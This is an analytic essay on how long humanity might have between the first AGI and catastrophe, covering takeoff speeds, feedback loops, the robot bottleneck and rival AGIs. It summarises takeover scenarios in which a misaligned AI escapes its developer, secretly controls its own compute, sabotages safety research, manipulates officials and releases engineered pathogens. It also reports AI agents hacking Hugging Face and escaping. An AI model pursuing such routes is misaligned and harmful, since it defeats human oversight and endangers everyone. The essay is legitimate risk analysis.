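# The Time Between the First AGI and Catastrophe, and Whether Humans Could Build Other AI Systems Within It

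## The claim, and the times it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Researchers who study its dangers worry that the first AGI may be *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its developers and users would not endorse. (An *aligned* system has goals they would endorse.) A misaligned AGI might pursue its goals by gaining power. These researchers most fear a *takeover*, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

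Even a very capable AGI would probably need some time to get that far, because it starts as software on computers that people own, in buildings they can disconnect from the grid. Stories about how it might win fall roughly into two groups. In a fast takeover, which lasts days, weeks or months, the AGI improves itself very quickly, escapes its developer's control and wins with technology nobody else has, such as microscopic factories. In a slow takeover, which lasts years or decades, it gathers money, influence and scientific knowledge at closer to a human pace, and turns on people once it is likely to succeed. For example, it might run a biology group until that group can make a disease capable of wiping out humanity.

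The division suggests that what people could do before a catastrophe depends on how long they have. If they have only weeks, they are limited to the AI systems already running, the shutdown procedures already in place and the safety methods already tested. Over years, they can also build more AGIs, some of which might help to contain the first, and they can try safety methods on real AGIs, see which fail and try again.

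Cotton-Barratt and Ord made an early version of this argument in a short note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014. They observed that safety researchers are limited by not knowing what form AGI will take. Once it exists, researchers who still had time could work on the actual threat, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and the total amount of safety work might grow to perhaps hundreds of times the earlier total. Competitors would also have time to develop comparable systems. The multipliers are guesses, and the note leaves open whether a world with several powerful AI systems is better on the whole.

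### Where the window starts and ends

The *window* is the time from the first AGI to the *point of no return*, the moment after which humans can no longer prevent the catastrophe, even if it has not yet happened. Both the start and the end of the window are easy to misidentify.

An AGI may already be months old when the company that built it announces it, which is when most people would start counting. AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that can do the job of the best human coders, faster and more cheaply. By June it has what the scenario calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The public first hears that AGI exists in July, and gets to use only a cheaper, weaker version.

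People also use "AGI" loosely. Ajeya Cotra, writing for Planned Obsolescence, notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder milestone in mind, which exaggerates the time they expect between AGI and radical superintelligence. Calling a weaker system AGI similarly lengthens the measured time between the first AGI and catastrophe, without delaying any catastrophe.

The far end comes earlier than the word "takeover" suggests. In 2020 Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that forecasters should care about the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. That day might fall years before any AI system commands governments or armies. He gave three examples:

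- A superhuman AGI is still in its box, but nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon build and deploy their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down, while safety techniques fall further behind.
- AI-driven persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

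Persuasion tools and profitable narrow systems could do their damage before anyone has built an AGI, in which case the period between the first AGI and catastrophe would never begin. The boxed AGI scenario poses a different problem for the claim, because the AGIs that other people are about to build make that situation hopeless.

Any estimate of the time between the point of no return and the visible disaster is guesswork, but AI 2027 gives dates. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI could perhaps attempt an open coup then, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it works through good advice and traded favours instead. It starts killing people in mid-2030 by releasing a dozen engineered pathogens in major cities, in a passage quoted by the Des Moines magazine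 Cityview (2025). That is about two and a half years after the point of no return, so anyone who waited for unmistakable evidence would have acted too late.

A single "point" is a simplification, and Kokotajlo concedes that influence might fade over several years. A discussion of the LessWrong post *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* covered a "soft" version, in which people could in theory still switch the systems off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. One commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so its temporary absence is hardly a point of no return. That seems right for ordinary politics, but it is less reassuring where AI systems advise the officials whose will has to return, as they do in the OpenBrain story.

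### Takeoff and takeover

*Takeoff* is the growth of AI capability from AGI to *superintelligence*, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the older literature, including Cotton-Barratt and Ord's note, compares fast and slow takeoffs, which readers could mistake for fast and slow takeovers.

The labels are slippery even before that confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, reserves "slow" for takeoffs of decades or centuries, calls months or years "moderate" and minutes to days "fast". For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, years already count as slow. Bostrom models the process with one equation:

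Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. This is a *software feedback loop* if the gains come only from better algorithms and training, without new hardware. If recalcitrance stays low, growth becomes explosive.

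All of this concerns how quickly a system gets smarter, which is a separate question from how quickly a smart system gains control over the physical world. Cotra argues that disagreement about the second question lies behind much of the dispute over AI risk. On the fast view she describes, AI research automates itself and produces vastly superhuman systems within months, while physical technology barely changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs machines that can also build chips and everything else the AI runs on, so the whole process takes years and people can see it happening.

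So the two speeds can differ. OpenBrain's AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, but then waits to kill people until it has enough robots to carry on without them. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described physical embodiment and infrastructure as the main bottleneck once AGI exists in data centres. In the opposite case, takeoff never starts. AI systems of roughly human ability come to run companies, police forces and supply chains, and gradually gain influence until nobody can do without them. Such systems might also take control abruptly, during a war or a serious cyberattack, without first becoming superintelligent.

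One of the sharper disagreements in a July 2025 exchange about the AI 2027 scenario was over whether the need for factories and robots guarantees a long window. The exchange followed a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, feared that aligned AI systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose to it. Tom Davidson, who also studies takeoff speeds, replied that a six-month delay looks fine if physical construction holds up a takeover for years.

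Davidson's reply is good if an AGI remains easy to shut down until it controls an industrial base. But if it becomes hard to shut down once officials trust it and rivals have gone out of business or merged, the window can close before most of the robots are delivered, so even a slow takeover can have a short window.

### The comparison as inequalities

Let *W* be the length of the window. Let *L* be the *lead*, the calendar time a follower needs to reach what the front-runner has now. A second AGI arrives in time if

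*W* > *L*

Safety work on the new danger has a later start, because people must first notice the danger and agree to act. Let *D* be the time this takes, counted from the first AGI, and *S* the length of the safety programme. The programme finishes in time if

*W* − *D* > *S*

*D* could be large. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the decisions of this period will come much faster than human institutions are designed to handle. Preparation can reduce *D*, and any part of the safety programme that researchers complete before the first AGI exists reduces *S*.

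The OpenBrain story gives enough dates to calculate the times being compared. The dates are invented, so they illustrate the comparison but aren't evidence about the real world.

| Quantity | Value in the scenario |
|---|---|
| *W*, the window | about 9 months (March to December 2027) |
| *L*, the lead | 2 to 3 months over the Chinese rival DeepCent; 6 months or more over other US companies |
| *D*, time to notice and decide | about 7 months (March to the October vote on whether to keep using the AI) |
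| *W* − *D*, time left for safety work | about 2 months |

A second AGI arrives half a year before the catastrophe, but humanity still loses because the rival's AI is also misaligned. Safety work would have to fit into about two months. The two-month figure doesn't depend on when the AI first counted as AGI, because moving the start from March to June shortens both *W* and *D* by three months. It does depend on people's decisions. In the racing ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and a vote to stop would have delayed the end of the window.

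We can therefore conclude little from knowing only that the window lasts weeks or years. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical race in which two competitors trail OpenBrain by only one month. A six-week window would give those competitors time to build AGIs too, but a five-year window would be too short for a safety programme that takes ten years.

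A second AGI can come about in two quite different ways. Competitors may build one anyway, for profit or for national advantage, in projects that were running before the first AGI existed. Nobody has to notice any danger for this to happen, so only the lead matters. But nobody has picked these systems for their safety either, and their developers are likely to use similar methods and similar data, so they may well share the first system's faults. (Copies of the first AGI, which its developer might license out by the thousand, would presumably share all of them.)

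People could also build an AGI as a response, with the purpose of having one they can trust. Such a project can take more care over alignment. It also starts late, if it starts only once people have noticed and decided, and with a building time of *B* it succeeds only if

*W* − *D* > *B*

Kokotajlo considers a project of this kind in the world of his scenario, where some academics or a minor company might work out in 2028 how to make an aligned, human-level AGI. He judges that this would be "too little, too late" and that the AI already in power would probably sabotage it.

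### What has to be true for the claim to hold

The inequalities concern only timing. Extra time provides the claimed protection only if four other conditions hold: the first AGI is misaligned, it cannot win at once, it cannot stop people from building other AI systems, and those later systems help.

The argument assumes that the first AGI is misaligned. If it were aligned, people would not need a second AGI to protect them from it, though they might still need protection from whoever controls it or from a misaligned AGI that comes later.

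Writers usually discuss whether an AGI could win at once in terms of a *decisive strategic advantage*. Bostrom's standard definition, which *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* repeats, is an advantage, in technology or anything else, large enough for one actor to achieve "complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, so an actor facing better defences or stronger rivals needs more powerful technology. The same entry suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI system could kill most people in an attack that also destroyed the system itself, which would close the window even though the system never had a decisive strategic advantage. The claim therefore requires an AGI that can neither dominate the world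 nor devastate it on short notice.

An AGI too weak for either might still be able to hinder competitors. The post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives a reason to doubt that it could stop them all. It argues that in a realistically slow takeoff, the first AGI cannot make nanobots that melt everyone else's chips and would have to use conventional methods, such as hacking rivals' software. The post is about an AGI that follows its owners' orders, but the technical limits would apply to a misaligned one too. Kokotajlo worries that conventional methods may be enough. The first AGI's company could drive rivals out of business with better products, or absorb them in a merger that politicians approve. Safety research is also vulnerable, since a misaligned AGI that does much of the research can do it badly on purpose.

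Whether the later AGIs would help is a separate question. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether the future will hold one superintelligence or several, argues that several are likely to be safer because humans are less likely to lose all their power. The argument is easiest to accept if at least one of them is aligned, and alignment takes time. Kokotajlo expects the extra work of aligning an AGI to set a company back by more than three months. If so, other developers would need longer to build an aligned AGI than to match the first AGI's capabilities, and the time before catastrophe may be long enough to build a second AGI but too short to build an aligned one.

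## How fast the first AGI could take over

Before it could overpower humanity, an AGI of roughly human ability would have to become much more capable, most likely by improving its own software, and gain enough control over the physical world to manage without human cooperation. These two stages can overlap, and an AGI might be able to skip one, so the length of the window is not simply the sum of their lengths. People who expect a window of weeks usually think both stages are short, while people who expect years usually think at least one is long.

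### The software feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at every kind of intellectual work could design even better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

Researchers at an AI company think of ways to get more capability out of the same computing power, try them on small models, and use the successful ones in the next big training run. Once AI systems can do all of this, the company could run as many AI researchers as its chips allow. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times faster than a human. Each gain in software efficiency would let the same chips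 run more or better AI researchers, which would speed up the search for the next gain. But the next gain would also be harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first.

Good skips over that second effect when he writes "unquestionably." Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought compare the two effects by asking how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If that number, *r*, is above one, progress speeds up even if the company never buys another chip, and if it is below one, progress slows down.

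A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. After each doubling of efficiency, work gets done twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. So

Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before if *r* = 2, and twice as long if *r* = 0.5. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first takes four months.

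| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 8 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 340 years |

Small differences in *r* near 1 matter a great deal. Lowering *r* from 1.2 to 0.8 lengthens the time from two years to eight, and nobody can currently measure *r* well enough to tell those values apart.

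The best recent attempt to estimate the return to research is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, algorithms triple in efficiency each year. Research staff and the chips used for experiments have also grown about threefold a year, so the return is almost exactly one. But the paper lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5-fold a year (for the initial training of the largest models) to tenfold (for the whole development process). These give returns from about 0.8 to 2.1, a range that covers most of the table.

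The model also lets doublings become unrealistically short when *r* is large. In practice, a software improvement does nothing until someone trains an AI model that uses it. If training makes each doubling take at least two months, the thirteen months in the top row become twenty-three. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model in 2026 and found that very fast takeoffs became less likely.

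### Chips, data and the parts of research that AI does badly

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, but the table assumes that research needs only more and better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other training that never directly became part of a product, and only 10% for final training runs.

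A fixed stock of chips is only a mild constraint if good researchers can make up for having fewer experiments, perhaps by choosing better ones or learning more from small ones. Otherwise, most of those 20,000 AI researchers will be waiting for results. An attempt to estimate this trade-off from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure it by randomly varying how much of each their teams get or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

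Data might also run short, particularly if most of what is called algorithmic progress has really been progress in collecting and filtering data. If AI systems are good at some parts of research but bad at others, progress may speed up only briefly. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive parts, and AI makes one almost free. The total cost falls by nearly half, and it will not fall much further until AI gets better at the other part. Some components also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

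These arguments make a very short first stage less likely, but they don't rule it out. A spurt of progress only has to last long enough to produce an AGI that can take over. Nobody knows whether that would require more than human ability, or how much more.

### What forecasters expect

In February 2025, Greenblatt's median estimate was that algorithms would improve by five to six orders of magnitude in the year after AI systems fully automate AI research. One chip could then do as much as 100,000 to a million chips could before. Under the relationship between computing power and capability that Cunningham and colleagues use, that would equal about five or six years of progress at the pace of mid-2026. This conversion is rough because it extends the relationship well beyond the data behind it.

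Greenblatt is far from certain. In his 25th-percentile case, automation barely speeds up progress, probably because experiments need more chips than the company has.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, divides takeoff into milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with an Automated Coder, followed by an AI that matches or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of intellectual work, and then superintelligence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

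That middle milestone is closest to what most people mean by AGI, so part of what the project calls takeoff happens before AGI arrives. The forecast time from Automated Coder to superintelligence is therefore longer than the first stage.

In the project's later 2026 update, adding training runs made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland then made their personal forecasts faster than the model's, in Lifland's case mainly because the model leaves out AI systems that design chips, make chips and automate the wider economy. A third author, Brendan Halstead, limited the time between the Automated Coder and the top-expert AI. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence, and a maximum of two, five or ten years in most simulations. He thinks counting automated chip research would make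 takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. The forecasts are for a world that moves as fast as technology allows, without government intervention.

Even forecasters known for expecting rapid change take seriously a range from months to several years. Their estimates mostly combine a model with personal judgement about its missing parts, and most of the forecasters work closely together, so I would not treat agreement among them as independent confirmation.

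### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

By 2026 researchers could check the loop against data from real companies, though only for systems weaker than AGI. Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the return to research is one, those 4.5 points have to double research effort for the next doubling to happen as fast. That is about 15% more research effort per point.

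Their rough estimate of the real figure is 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which is equivalent to 9% compounded over those 16 points. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. The feedback loop was speeding up research, but it was not yet strong enough to keep accelerating without more people and chips.

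The 9% figure could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their speed-up, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. But the figure is an average, and the most recent points are probably worth more than the early ones. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the same formula gives a threshold of only about 7% per point, which would mean the loop was already sustaining itself.

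Newer evidence points to faster progress. On 5 November 2026 METR published an eleven-week assessment based on confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. In September 2026 Anthropic had reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because METR's range includes values well below two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts that range at roughly 1.3 to 3.

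Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that AI assistance does not directly give a company more chips or data, and that research has steep diminishing returns, so twice the progress requires much more than twice the research. Linch reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, puts the research speed-up at about tenfold, while Anthropic's staff say twelvefold.

These figures are close to the threshold. Research effort would have needed to rise nearly twelvefold for the loop to sustain itself over the 16 points between the two Claude models. But Anthropic has released better models since then, which raises the threshold, and making researchers work ten times faster does not increase everything else research needs tenfold. The average still seems to fall short of the threshold, although the latest gains might not.

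Outsiders can't check much of this. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the METR study, redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, and was about to go public. Such a company benefits from appearing to pull ahead. METR has more reason to be careful, but a year of benchmark scores from one company is weak evidence for a general law.

Progress can also accelerate without the acceleration sustaining itself. For example, progress could speed up temporarily with *r* below one because a company has just handed a lot of work to AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which is above one when each improvement leads to more improvement than it took to produce. Progress can be rapid with the number below one and, more worryingly, the number can rise above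 one before anyone sees progress accelerate. Naam (2026) was sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September before METR's study came out, but even then the absence of a visible explosion would not have settled the matter.

People still do much of the work in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

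All of this evidence is about the period before AGI, and it is hard to say what it means for the window. A strong loop brings the first AGI closer and, if it stays strong, also shortens the first stage. But if AI systems find the easy software improvements before AGI arrives, fewer will remain afterwards, which might make the first stage longer.

AI progress may also accelerate unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is most likely to improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as coding, mathematics and tuning algorithms. A computer can't quickly check success at running a factory, winning over a government or doing laboratory biology. An AI could become superhuman at AI research while remaining mediocre at much of what a takeover requires, though it might then discover a way to learn the rest quickly.

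### Power, chips, robots and repair

Software is only one of the feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. In a Forethought paper on three types of intelligence explosion, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two others, in which AI systems design better chips and produce more of them. Cotra said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the physical loops would have to include the factories that make the chips, the machines that make the factories' equipment, the machines that make those machines, and so on back to raw materials.

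Data centres currently depend on people to run power stations, deliver fuel, repair transmission lines, replace failed servers and maintain cooling systems. If a misaligned AGI killed everyone before it had robots for these jobs, its data centres might shut down within days or weeks. Solar panels and batteries could keep some running for longer, but chips fail, and the AGI would have no way to make new ones. Greenblatt raises the same worry about a takeover that starts with biological weapons. The AI might win and then decay because nobody is left to build anything.

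An AGI that plans ahead would therefore try to secure either robots or people who keep working for it. Dependence on human labour gives an AGI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it needn't stop the AGI from taking control. Governments and companies also depend on workers who have little say over them. Workers have power over an AGI only if enough of them know what is happening, agree to stop work and can do so at the same time. Someone who replaces servers for a contractor may not know which AI system the servers run or what its goals are.

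The first AGI can remove humans safely only once it can maintain and expand its own hardware. But it may become impossible to stop much sooner, once it can keep enough people working.

Cotra expects AI systems to surpass the best human experts at everything people can do remotely on a computer in the early 2030s. She guesses that they will close the physical loop a year or a couple of years later, using human labour to build the first robots, which would then take over the work. She is very unsure how hard this will be. She thinks it could be quick mainly because robotics is now improving for the same reasons as the rest of AI: large models, a lot of data and learning by imitation.

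Suppose an AGI starts with 100,000 capable robots and needs 100 million to run its supply chain, which is about ten doublings. If the number of robots doubles every year, this takes ten years, and if it doubles every three months, two and a half. Cotra's guess seems to require either very fast doubling or far fewer robots. The AGI could well need fewer, since if it only wanted to survive, it would not need an economy that also feeds and houses eight billion people. It could run fewer chips, make cruder ones and expand later.

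The dispute over doubling times is about economic growth. Cotra and her interviewer Rob Wiblin describe experts whose predictions for AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Some expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while others expect growth to peak at over 1,000% a year.

The slower camp observes that growth in the richest economies has stayed at about 2% a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, television, computers and the internet. People predicted a boom from each new technology, but none showed up in the statistics. The faster camp replies that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so it isn't fixed at 2%. It rose because more people had more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. If AI systems and robots can do everything needed to make more AI systems and robots, they could restart that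 loop without waiting for children to grow up. Specific bottlenecks might hold growth below 1,000% a year, but the faster camp sees no reason for them to hold it at 2%, or even 10%.

The faster camp's argument is good once robots can do everything. It applies much less to the period before that, which is the one that matters for a second AGI, because physical production still depends on people then, and people can refuse. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A trusted AGI might overcome such resistance by making its neighbours rich or by convincing a government that it needs robot factories to keep up with a rival. A distrusted AGI would probably have to wait or find a way around the resistance.

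### Possible shortcuts

People who expect a fast takeover think an AGI could find such a workaround. They usually mention persuasion, hacking, biology or new manufacturing technology, which would help with different problems.

Persuasion would let the AGI get people to do physical tasks, so it wouldn't need robots. It could recruit loyal followers, pay people who don't ask questions, or advise leaders so well that they do what it wants. Ordinary skill at this would be enough for a slow takeover. A takeover within weeks would require something closer to quickly getting people to act wildly against their own interests, and Greenblatt is not sure this is possible.

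Hacking would give an AGI computers, money and secrets. This is the least speculative of the four, because AI systems already hack. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Linch counts the attack among several escapes and attacks that AI companies failed to prevent that summer. An AGI running on hacked computers would be harder to switch off. It could also damage rival projects or shut down a power grid, though it would still need people to repair the grid.

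A biological attack could kill most people quickly. Greenblatt thinks this may be technically feasible for AI systems that are only as capable as humans, provided they are fast and coordinate very well. On its own, such an attack would kill people whose labour the AGI needs, so in his scenario the AGI first builds an industrial base staffed by robots or by people it keeps alive. An AGI that did not care about its own survival could skip that step, and the time between the first AGI and catastrophe could then be very short.

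Of the four, only new manufacturing technology would remove the dependence itself. In Cotra's summary of the view in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), someone rather suddenly creates an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or ants, and it has extreme effects on the physical world almost at once. The standard example is nanotechnology, tiny machines that can build things and copy themselves. Ten doublings would take ten years for robots that double every year, but less than a day for machines that reproduced as fast as bacteria.

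Bacteria already copy themselves at that speed, using sunlight, sugar and common elements, but it is unclear whether an AGI could design something as fast that also makes computer chips. That depends mainly on how far intelligence can replace experiment. Human engineers need many rounds of trial and error because their theories and simulations are imperfect, and each round takes as long as the materials take to react or the cells take to grow. A superintelligence would surely need fewer rounds. The physical stage might last weeks if it needs three rounds, but could last years if it needs three hundred, with equipment that people have to build and operate. No existing evidence shows which is closer to the truth, and people's answers seem to depend mostly on how they picture superintelligence.

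### Four takeover stories and their timetables

Published scenarios combine these assumptions in different ways. They show which step each author considers slow, but they are not evidence about how fast a takeover would be, because an author can make any step take any amount of time.

In AI 2027, the rise to superintelligence takes nine months and ends at about the time humans lose control. Most of the remaining two and a half years are spent building a robot economy with the government's approval.

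Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a story in 2025 in which an AI takeover takes two years. An AI system at a fictional company becomes misaligned while automating the company's research, secretly gains control of the computers it runs on, and later uses war and engineered pathogens against humanity. It spends most of the two years becoming more capable and preparing in secret, and the open attack is short. The takeover can happen this quickly because the AI does not wait for a large robot workforce before it attacks.

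Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a longer story, in which the takeover is slower than their reputation suggests. The AI escapes from its developer but at first avoids making itself much smarter, because it can't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals. It releases a disease that leaves survivors dependent on AI-designed treatments, and people then give it more computers and build more robots to replace the workers who have died. Replacing human labour takes up most of the story's timeline. The AI becomes superintelligent only later, and then develops the technology that kills the remaining humans. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict this path, and they think a real superintelligence might well find a faster one.

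*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power as AI replaces them, with no escape or attack by an AI and perhaps no single misaligned AGI. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, governments come to rely on taxes from AI rather than from people, and AI produces more and more of the culture. Institutions that had to care about people because they needed their work, taxes or military service gradually lose that reason to care. This would be slow because AI would first have to spread through the economy and the state, which could plausibly take decades.

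| Scenario | Slowest step | When people lose the ability to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Building a robot economy | About two and a half years before the killing starts |
| Clymer's story | Growing more capable and preparing in secret | Probably before anyone sees an attack |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story | Replacing human labour after the disease | Perhaps when the AI escapes, certainly before it becomes superintelligent |
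| *Gradual Disempowerment* | The spread of AI through institutions | No clear date |

The last-column entries for Clymer and for Yudkowsky and Soares are interpretations, because neither story depends on an exact date. But in all three stories with a hostile AI, people lose control before the physical stage is over, so slow factories and scarce robots do little to lengthen the window.

*Gradual Disempowerment* fits the claim about a second AGI least well, because the process it describes lasts long enough for companies to build thousands of AGIs. Each one that replaces a worker or an official brings humans a little closer to losing control.

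## How soon a second AGI would follow the first

A second AGI arrives in time only if the window is longer than the front-runner's lead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly compared the length of takeoff with the front-runner's lead over the next project to judge whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible.

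To get a sense of realistic gaps, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
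| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Spying and published research often helped the follower, and seeing that something works encourages others to build it. Bostrom thought globalisation and better surveillance might shorten such gaps, but he didn't expect them to vanish, because some projects will have better staff or better luck. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch its rival closely.

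Six races between the same two superpowers are weak evidence about AI companies, and bombs, unlike algorithms, require factories. Bostrom suggested that mathematical inventions might be a better comparison. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, which academics didn't discover until 1976 and 1978. Anyone comparing published work at the time would have thought the academics were first.

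A rival AGI can also arrive in time but be too weak to matter. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with the front-runner six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself. Its progress then speeds up, and it becomes superintelligent in three more months. When the front-runner finishes, its rival is still three months away from that speedup. The world has had two AGIs for half a year, but one is now a superintelligence and the other is not much better than a skilled human. Bostrom thought the front-runner could then permanently disable its competitors.

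### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even in a gradual takeoff, one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He started from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. If Christiano is right, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an advantage as 30 years did then.

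People often objected that no single project would innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which a project can extend its lead without doing so. Each project can use its own secret ideas and all public ones. The project with the most secret ideas therefore has the most to work with, even if everyone else together discovers far more. Having more ideas also helps it discover new ones, so its lead grows.

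He thought a company could keep its secrets for long enough, because people would still leak and spy at roughly today's rate while research went much faster. He also thought the company wouldn't need to sell its best technology, because investors already support AI companies through years of losses. He put the chance that some project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

The historical premise is open to doubt. A modern army sent 30 years into the past would soon run out of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and the United States lost in Afghanistan despite a technological lead of at least 30 years.

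Kokotajlo found a bigger problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. A lead in ideas is the number of ideas the front-runner has and the follower lacks. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to get as many ideas as the front-runner has now. They are related by

Lead in time = lead in ideas ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

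He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the front-runner gets further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time stays the same.

AI projects learn a lot from public research. Kokotajlo imagined two projects as cars, with public research as a strong wind that blows equally on both and supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration. The first car then gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

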